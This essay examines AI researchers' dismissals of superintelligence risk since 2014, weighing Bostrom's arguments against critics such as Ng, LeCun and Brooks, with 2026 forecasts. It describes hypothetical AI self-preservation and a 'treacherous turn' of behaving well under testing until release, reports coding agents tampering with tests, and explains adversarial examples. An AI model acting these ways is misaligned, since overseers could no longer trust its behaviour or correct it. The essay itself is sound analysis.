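# Machine learning researchers' dismissals of superintelligence risk since 2014

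## What Bostrom argued and how the warnings reached the public

Superintelligence risk is the possibility that machines far more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. For decades the idea interested a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. It reached a wide public in 2014 through a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. Bill Gates added his own warning early in 2015. Many of the people who built AI systems thought the worry was mistaken, and some of the most prominent said so in interviews, essays and talks. The dispute has now run for twelve years, long enough for some claims on each side to be tested against evidence.

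### The argument of the book

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, and the definition leaves open whether the machine is conscious. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September, according to Chen (2014) in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. It became a best-seller despite being dense and heavy with endnotes, as The New Yorker reported in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

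Bostrom's argument starts from the claim that machines may one day exceed human intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should in principle be able to produce it too. Bostrom cautioned that this only sets an upper limit on the difficulty of the problem, and that the limit could be far beyond what human engineers can do. He also saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". If that happened quickly, the first project to build such a machine might get so far ahead of the others that nobody could restrain the machine.

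A lot depends on that "quickly". GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was deciding whether the subject deserved money, thought it highly uncertain how fast AI would pass from below human level to above it. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), it gave the counterexample of chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

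In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) had already addressed what such a machine would want. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One objection is that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that counting grains of sand forever is pointless. Bostrom replied that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and obey, a system could lack whatever faculty grasps them and still be superb at planning. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man might be called irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

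The orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that it implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also allowed exceptions: a very dim system has no room for a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong later defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Arguing that such minds are dangerous, and not just possible, requires a further premise, which Bostrom supplied in the book. He argued that a goal like computing the digits of pi is technically much easier to build in than a goal like human welfare, so without a special effort the first superintelligence may end up with a crude goal like the first. A critic can accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject that premise.

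Why would a machine that only wants digits of pi be a threat to anyone? This is where instrumental convergence comes in, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Bostrom listed five:

- staying in operation
- keeping one's goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- better technology
- more resources

None of them requires an instinct. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal by still being around, which is reason enough to avoid being switched off. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this, a term the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used in 2008. Bostrom observed that people have no drive to fill out tax returns but do it to avoid trouble.

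Modest goals do not obviously help. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, then repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but as long as checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring the means to check. Bostrom did hedge the thesis, noting that an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others would trust it in a bargain, and that it might not find expansion worthwhile if it had equally powerful rivals or if its technology made expansion take too many resources. In his better-known example, the goal is as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, explained why a machine with that goal would be better off without people, even if it bore them no malice. People might switch it off, which would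 mean fewer paperclips, and they contain atoms that could become paperclips.

The last step in Bostrom's argument is that a mistake might be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a collapsed bridge, and build better the next time. Bostrom argued that nobody gets to learn this way from an AI strong enough to resist correction, so the number of such failures will be "either zero or one". Testing in advance may help less than people hope. Suppose a laboratory keeps its system in a closed environment and releases it only after a long run of good behaviour. A system with harmful goals will behave as well there as a harmless one if it understands that good behaviour will get it released. Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". He imagined decades in which smarter cars crash less and smarter military robots do less collateral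 damage, leading everyone to conclude from accurate data that smarter systems are safer.

Bostrom also told his argument as a story in *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014). A flock of sparrows flies off to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, and puts off the question of how to tame an owl. The two or three birds who stay behind to work on taming find it very hard, especially because they have no owl to practise on.

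Bostrom thought he had shown less than many readers assumed. He wrote that the argument still had "loose ends" and that a plausible default outcome was catastrophe, which is weaker than a prediction. In the preface he wrote, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." But he thought the alternatives were worse, above all the view that people could safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence for the time being.

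### How soon

Bostrom did not claim that superintelligence was near, though many people who replied to him thought he had. He said in the preface that no part of the argument depended on an approaching breakthrough, and thought it "somewhat likely" that machines would surpass human intelligence sometime this century. He reported surveys of AI experts on human-level AI, defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom leaned towards later dates than the experts did, and thought there was a more than 10% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2100. He answered "Nobody knows" when an interviewer asked him in September 2014 how long humanity had.

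Luke Muehlhauser made the same point that December in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit that had worked on the problem for years, and he too expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did. He wanted work to start at once because he thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. The case for early work therefore depends on how long that preparation takes compared with how long human-level AI takes to arrive. Both are unknown, and a distant arrival date justifies waiting only if the preparation is short.

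### What AI could do in 2014 and 2015

The caution about dates made sense given the systems of the day. Bostrom described essentially all of them as narrow, each able to do only one task, such as playing chess, filtering spam or planning deliveries. Speech recognition had become good enough that he drafted fragments of the book with it. Machine translation was imperfect but usable. In Go, the best programs played like very strong amateurs, and he guessed that they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

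The excitement in the field came from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks whose settings adjust automatically to fit data. Its showpiece was image labelling. Researchers trained a network on about a million photographs that people had already labelled, a method called supervised learning, and the network then named the objects in new photographs. In 2014 the technique was spreading fast from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter, as Noema noted in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Google had just bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose own showpiece was a program that learnt old Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. In February 2015 DeepMind's researchers reported that it played more than half of 49 games about as well as a professional games tester, or better. The network had to be trained afresh for each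 game and could not play one game using what it had learnt from another.

A researcher who knew these systems well could reasonably find talk of superintelligence odd, but the systems improved quickly. DeepMind's Go program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, less than two years after Bostrom guessed that this would take a decade. Bostrom had also reported a common view that a machine that understood language as well as an adult would be at or very near human level in everything else. Programs that converse fluently on almost any subject reached the public in late 2022.

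### The warnings

The first prominent warning came before Bostrom's book. On 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, *The Independent* published an article by Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. They wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity's response to AI with hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and just telling them to call on arrival.

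Musk followed in early August with a tweet that recommended Bostrom's book and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet was shared thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. On 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI possibly humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared its invention to summoning a demon, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Hawking made his best-known statement, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", on 2 December in reply to a question about his new speech software, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Gates spoke last, in an online question session on 28 January 2015. He said he was concerned, though he expected machines to take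 over many jobs first and to become a worry only a few decades after that, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

These short remarks by famous people reached the public with almost none of the argument behind them. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in a news agency report on Hawking's warning, opened with the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and with *The Terminator*. Bostrom had already complained of a "good-story bias" that favours entertaining scenarios over probable ones. A researcher who learned of the idea from newspapers would have read about killer robots, and quite a few of the early dismissals were of that scenario.

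### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run non-profit, tried a different approach by bringing AI researchers together with people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. It then released an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January. Four days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported over 70 initial signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main AI association. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

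Both camps have sometimes read too much into the signatures on the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and the text does not contain the words superintelligence or extinction. Loss of control came up only in an attached document, as one topic among many, and GiveWell could not tell how many of the signatories meant to endorse it. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, was one of the first to sign. Later that month, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*, he said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk. The letter shows that the field did not refuse to discuss safety altogether, but it is not evidence that the signatories feared for humanity's survival.

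### Three kinds of dismissal

Researchers who rejected the warnings were often answering different questions. Some held that the danger is not real, for example because superintelligence is impossible or because a superintelligent machine would have no reason to harm anybody. They disputed Bostrom's premises, and their objections, if correct, would hold in any decade.

Others granted that the danger might be real but thought it too distant to work on. Progress in AI could lead someone who held this view in 2015 to drop it some years later, changing only their estimate of when the danger would arrive.

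The remaining complaint is that talking about superintelligence does harm, because it frightens the public, invites bad laws, puts research funding at risk or draws attention away from damage that AI already does. This could be true even if Bostrom was right about everything, and testing it would mostly mean studying politics and budgets rather than AI systems. A speaker may make all of these complaints in one interview and switch between them when challenged.

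Thinking that the catastrophe probably won't happen is not a dismissal. In one survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, which Muehlhauser summarised in the World Economic Forum article, respondents gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. Someone with that view may still want the research done. GiveWell made the same distinction when it looked for good arguments that the risk was not worth preparing for. It approached senior computer scientists and read an online debate about the book, and found the arguments largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many of them were about conscious, hostile machines, when the worry was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

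### The main speakers

Five researchers appear again and again on the dismissive side:

- Andrew Ng taught machine learning at Stanford and led research at the Chinese search company Baidu; in 2015 he compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.
- Yann LeCun headed Facebook's AI laboratory and had pioneered the kind of neural network used for image labelling.
- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.
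- Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.
- Michael Jordan, at Berkeley, was one of the most cited scholars in machine learning and statistics.

LeCun and Etzioni are on the Future of Life Institute's list of the letter's prominent signatories. Russell, whose textbook much of the field learned from, was the dismissers' most persistent opponent within it. Geoffrey Hinton, of Toronto and Google, and Yoshua Bengio, of Montreal, also signed the letter, eight years before their own warnings made headlines. They had kept neural network research going when few others believed in it, and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun.

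## The argument that the danger is too distant to work on

Andrew Ng gave this argument its best-known form in late February 2015, when the American news site Fusion asked him about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overpopulation might become a serious problem there hundreds of years from now, once people had settled the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In the same interview, which appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

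### How the comparison changed

Ng repeated the comparison for two years, but what he compared to overpopulation on Mars kept changing. In early February 2015, before he brought in Mars, he dismissed "evil killer robots", arguing that software could become more intelligent without becoming sentient, according to Garling (2015) in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*. By September he was dismissing killer robots and "super-intelligence hype" together, now arguing that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which is a narrow way to learn, as Harris (2015) reported in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*.

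In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer he wrote for the question site Quora early in 2016, Ng called the danger "AI evil superintelligence". On 9 March 2016 he was again calling it "killer robots", according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). In a Stanford talk that Lynch (2017) wrote up in March 2017, he called it "evil AI killer robots" and again dismissed it because AI had "no clear path" to sentience.

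The choice of word matters because Bostrom's argument does not depend on AI being evil or sentient. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

The phrase "killer robots" caused a different confusion, between autonomous weapons and superintelligence. In 2017, 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted Ng's comparison as the view of someone less concerned, in a version that ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". But an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be superintelligent, so the distance to superintelligence is irrelevant to whether to ban one.

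### What the argument assumes

Removing the references to evil and sentience leaves a serious argument. It depends on the assumptions that superintelligence is very far off, perhaps centuries, that nobody can do useful safety work before knowing how such a machine will be designed, and that effort spent on the problem now displaces more valuable work.

Ng's argument depends on three assumptions: superintelligence is far off, no useful work on the danger can be done now, and such work would use resources better spent elsewhere. If superintelligence were ten years away and nobody knew how to prepare, that would be an emergency and a reason to slow down. If useful work were possible today, a distant date would not rule it out, since some problems take a very long time to solve. If the work took almost no resources, or improved products enough to justify the effort, there would be little reason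 to object to it even if the danger were remote.

The comparison with Mars also relies on an assumption that Ng did not argue for, that people would have time to respond to the problem as it developed. A growing population on Mars would be visible for decades, and the settlers could adjust as it grew, whereas Bostrom worried about a mistake that nobody would be able to correct.

LeCun made a similar argument at about the same time, in an interview with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He would not say "never", because technology was advancing quickly, but he thought some things were so far off that "there's no reason to worry about it just now".

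### Centuries, or hours

Ng based his view of how far off the danger was on systems like those he built. He told Fusion that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the world's parallel English and Chinese text, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

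That was a reasonable inference in 2015, but it showed only that something was missing, not how long someone would take to find it. In his Quora answer, Ng called learning from unlabelled data an exciting direction and said that everyone hoped for a breakthrough, but admitted that "none of us can predict when there will be one". Garling (2015) reports in *Why ‘Deep Learning’ Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* that Ng also said he didn't know what would happen in five years. It is hard to be that uncertain and also confident that the danger is centuries away. A commenter made this point in March 2015 in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), arguing that if the date is uncertain, people should not be confident that they have all the time they need. Language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, reached the public less than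 seven years after the Quora answer.

Stuart Russell had supplied the standard counterexample in November 2014, before Ng mentioned Mars. He was commenting on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier 2014), which attacked AI fears as a new religion, and answering another commenter, Rodney Brooks, who had spoken of centuries. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world authority on radioactivity, called hopes of drawing power from the atom "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind the atomic bomb. Russell concluded that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough may be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

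It's a good example, but readers can take too much from it. Only hours passed between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea, but the first bomb came almost twelve years later. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Szilard recalled that he did not see how to find a suitable element or what experiments he would need. He first tried beryllium, which did not work, according to a colleague's recollection on Web of Stories. He had a workable design only after other scientists discovered that uranium splits. Russell also picked this single case because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often confident experts are wrong by this much. Russell himself said that it proved nothing about AI.

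According to one report, however, Rutherford spoke only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal", and he was right about those means. Ng's statement that he saw no realistic path to danger from "the stuff we work on today" may well have been true of the software of 2015 too. Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Rutherford's mistake shows that expertise in existing tools, though useful for judging what those tools can do, is a poor guide to when better ones will appear.

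### Whether anyone could prepare

Ng's best argument was that there was nothing useful to do about the danger yet. In the second Garling interview, he said that it might come hundreds of years from now from "a technology that we haven't heard of yet". He added that nobody had set foot on Mars, "so how can we productively worry about this problem now?"

Szilard's later career gives this some support. Katja Grace investigated whether his early start had made the world safer, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarised her findings. Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, perhaps to keep it secret or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. He had more success in persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a paper that led several countries to start weapons programmes.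 Grace thought that Szilard had probably slowed the German project, but the Germans fell so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. Szilard therefore gained rather little from foreseeing the technology more than a decade ahead. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because he was trying to control who got a weapon, not to design a machine that does what its makers want.

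A more direct test came in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that they thought researchers could start experimenting on at once. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, a group that Ng had helped to create. They dealt with the unknown design by leaving superintelligence out. They thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and that the same basic difficulties already arose in ordinary machine learning. Their subject was accidents, in which a designer has some objective in mind and the system that results does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

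- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but people have no time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
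- **Distributional shift:** it learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

Some of this work needed little more than careful thought. The obvious way to protect the vase is to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but that also gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing them. A better penalty compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because stopping suddenly may itself do damage. Amodei and colleagues proposed testing such ideas in a simulated room, with obstacles rearranged for each round, to see whether a program could learn to avoid breaking things that nobody had told it to protect.

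"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex. It has become more common, and developers now regularly catch coding agents that pass a test by tampering with it. The paper also suggested training a model to predict how people would judge a system's behaviour, so that people would need to judge only a small part of it directly. Christiano, Amodei and others turned this into a working method in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

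*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list, including the cleaning robot example, to explain AI accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that the original framework did not adequately address.

So Ng was wrong that there was nothing useful to do. A weaker, more defensible claim is that safety improves mainly as a by-product of progress in AI, so researchers have to wait for capable systems to practise on, like the sparrows without an owl in Bostrom's fable. This fits with the fact that nobody has fully solved any of the five problems, and that the method behind ChatGPT made AI more useful as well as better behaved. I think the claim is partly right, but researchers already had systems to practise on by 2016.

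### What the work would displace

In the Quora answer, Ng wrote that fears of "evil killer AI" were already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". In almost every version of the argument, he said they should worry about job losses instead. He gave no figures for the misallocation. The best-known sum at the time was Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's grants, one of which supported Christiano's part in *Concrete Problems*.

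"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is difficult to see as a diversion from useful work. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that reward hacking already required considerable extra effort from engineers and could go unnoticed in larger systems. They expected research on such problems to help with both near and distant risks, and they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI.

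Ng could be much milder in person. In March 2016, according to Higginbotham, he had no objection to other people setting up committees on the question, as long as he did not have to sit on one. That is a sensible division of labour, and most AI researchers in 2016 probably did have better things to do. But it leaves room for a few dozen people to work on the problem full-time, which is roughly what the people he was answering wanted. Calling the problem a phantom goes further, because it discourages those few dozen people too.

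### When waiting makes sense

Luke Muehlhauser argued that work should start early because preparation might take decades. If people want to be ready before the chance that human-level AI has arrived reaches 10%, they need to start at least as many years before that point as preparation takes.

| Preparation takes | Latest start if the chance reaches 10% in 2040 | Latest start if the chance reaches 10% in 2100 |
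|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2035 | 2095 |
| 20 years | 2020 | 2080 |
| 40 years | 2000 | 2060 |

Someone in 2015 who accepted the middle column could wait if preparation took five years, had five years left before starting if it took twenty, and was already fifteen years late if it took forty. Ng's view was closer to the right-hand column, where waiting was fine in every row, so his conclusion follows from his dates. But preparation has to be finished by the time the chance of arrival becomes too large to ignore, which can be decades before arrival becomes likely. In the surveys that Bostrom reported, the experts' median estimate was a 10% chance by 2022. On that estimate, even five years of preparation had to begin by 2017.

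Waiting also lets people learn more about the design, a benefit the table leaves out. If work that would take twenty years without knowing the design takes only ten once the design is clear, then work in the middle column could start in 2030 instead of 2020. This only helps if the design becomes clear at least ten years before the machine exists. If it becomes clear in 2035 and the machine arrives in 2040, the people who waited still need five more years, while those who began slowly in 2020 have just finished. Ng's argument therefore depends on a long warning period, for which he offered no evidence.

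Whether a probability counts as remote depends on the stakes. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells an exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi about Szilard's chain reaction. Fermi first responded "Nuts!", meaning that it was a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if people might die of it.

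A critic can reply that, with high enough stakes, this reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable catastrophe. The objection is fair against someone who multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by the value of the whole human future. It is weaker when the field's own experts put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 10%. Such AI did not arrive by 2022, but that was the likely outcome under a 10% estimate.

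### The dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the fullest recent forecasts. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about an AI that anyone could buy and that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047.

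Multiplying the figures together gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Bostrom's surveys gave an earlier date, with a 50% chance by 2040, but they asked about matching a typical person in most professions, which is much easier. Neither set of estimates puts the likely date centuries away. Ng's estimate was already unusual when he made it.

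The panel may also be too cautious. It forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In an earlier round, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

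Some forecasters expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One extrapolation gave mid-2027, and one of the three forecasters put the chance at 60% by January 2030. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and automating programming is a lower bar than human-level AI. The group's forecasts have also shifted considerably. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026).

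Ng's view of how far off advances were can also be checked against progress in speech, his own speciality. In September 2015 he told Harris that making conversation with a computer feel natural was "a distant goal". As a hard case, he described a caller who gives a phone number and then corrects the last digits in mid-sentence. Voice assistants built on language models now routinely handle such corrections. As of late 2026, the strongest models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

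By the panel's figures, the chance of AI that outperforms most professionals passes 10% some time before 2039. Anyone who wants to be ready by then and thinks preparation will take thirteen years or more should already have started. However, this evidence doesn't give a date for superintelligence, and the length of the preparation is as uncertain as it was in 2015.

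## The argument that deep learning is narrow and brittle

Ng's talk of centuries rested on a judgement that deep learning did one kind of thing well and was a long way from doing the rest. Other researchers made this case in more detail and supported it with experiments. Their evidence was mostly sound, but to conclude from it that there is no need to worry, one must also assume that the limits of the systems they tested are limits of deep learning itself, and that brittle systems, which tend to fail when their input differs slightly from what they were trained on, are safe.

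### Labels without understanding

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a Robohub essay dated 11 November 2014, Rodney Brooks told people who feared malevolent AI to "relax". He accepted that deep learning had made real progress. A network could learn to tell whether a picture showed a cat, or whether a rising temperature inside a jet engine meant something was about to fail. But the cat network had no grasp of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It couldn't explain how it reached an answer or work out what would follow if the answer were false. Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need all of these abilities, along with its own intentions and a deep understanding of people.

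Brooks's best example was his own product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which he thought was perhaps the most self-directed robot in the world. It starts work on a schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that people or houses exist. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to give such a robot the broad knowledge of a system like IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood.

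Brooks also didn't expect faster computers to close the gap. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics as well as more computation. He expected volitional AI to need much harder innovations than that, and "most likely, centuries". In the same essay he cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and he concluded that "no one knows". That conclusion is fair, but it also applies to his own estimate.

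Brooks (2015) made the point more generally in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. If a person says a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy, we can assume they could also point to the baby or find its mouth with a bottle, but we can't assume the same of a network that produces that caption. The networks of the time had no rule for how eyes and feet fit together, so they could mistake a collage of baby parts for a baby. Brooks called the captioning "performance" and the related abilities "competence". His other example was laptop chess programs, which outplayed every human but did not know they were playing a game and could not teach it.

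Michael Jordan was just as doubtful about claims that computers had solved vision. In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes 2014), an interview of 3 October 2014, he said that networks could report a cup or a dog in a scene but could not work out what would happen if somebody sat on something. He compared calling this a solution to vision to saying that physics was finished once Newton's apple fell. He also saw limits in how computers handled language. He doubted that Google would give a useful answer to "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?", partly because search engines handled the word "not" badly. Asked about the singularity, the idea of a runaway technological transformation, he said that he would find it entertaining, like science fiction, but that it gave him no ideas for algorithms.

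The headline made Jordan sound more hostile than he was. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014) relays his objection that he does not think big data is a delusion.

Jordan also said that understanding the deep principles of the brain would take decades or even hundreds of years, and Brooks repeated this in his essay. But this is weak evidence about AI. Jordan himself said that deep learning's most successful algorithm was backpropagation, which passes an error signal backwards through the layers of a network and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Brains pretty clearly don't do this. If engineers had got that far without understanding the brain, they might get further without understanding it.

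### The missing way of learning

Ng and LeCun complained more specifically about how the systems learned. Ng told Garling in February 2015 that deep learning was good at one thing, turning an input X into an output Y, and that "learning concepts is going to be hard". His translation programs needed large amounts of text, which also suggested that they had trouble learning concepts.

In an interview excerpted in *What can a Deep Learning system do* (2015), LeCun said that artificial systems lacked "some very basic principles of biological learning". His reason was that brains were so much better at unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data. In Communications of the ACM's *The Network Effect*, he explained that a system trained on labelled data can learn only the knowledge in its labels, whereas animals and people learn how the world works mostly by watching it.

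In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, LeCun compared how much information systems get from different kinds of learning. He measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A system that learns from rewards gets a few bits per trial, and one that learns from labels gets between ten and 10,000. One that predicts part of its input from the rest, such as the next frame of a video, gets millions, though they are less reliable. He also quoted an argument by Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections and a life lasts about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so setting all the connections would take something like 10<sup>5</sup> pieces of information per second. No teacher supplies labels at that rate, so the information must come from the senses.

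On this view, common sense is the ability to fill in blanks. LeCun illustrated this with a Winograd schema, a kind of test sentence computer scientists had devised to measure common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which object is meant, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. At the first public contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58% of a similar set of questions correctly, compared with about 45% for guessing.

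In September 2016, LeCun's full list of obstacles was predictive learning, reasoning, attention and episodic memory (O'Reilly, *Yann LeCun*). In April 2017, he said that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

### How a tiny change flips a label

The most striking evidence of brittleness came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool a network. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make a good image classifier give the wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, explained how this could happen.

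A very simple classifier might label greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is +0.01 for some pixels and −0.01 for the others, and adds up the results. It labels the picture "panda" if the total is above zero and "gibbon" if it is below zero.

1. A photograph of a panda gets a total of +0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.
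2. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, which is one per cent of the range from black to white. Pixels with a positive weight get slightly darker and pixels with a negative weight get slightly lighter.
3. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is next to nothing.
4. There are 10,000 pixels, so the total falls by 1.0, to −0.5. The label is now "gibbon".

In general, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. With 100 pixels, the total would have shifted by 0.01 and the picture would have kept its label. Random changes of the same size would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by about 0.01 even with all 10,000 pixels. The attack works because every change moves the total in the same direction and a photograph has many pixels.

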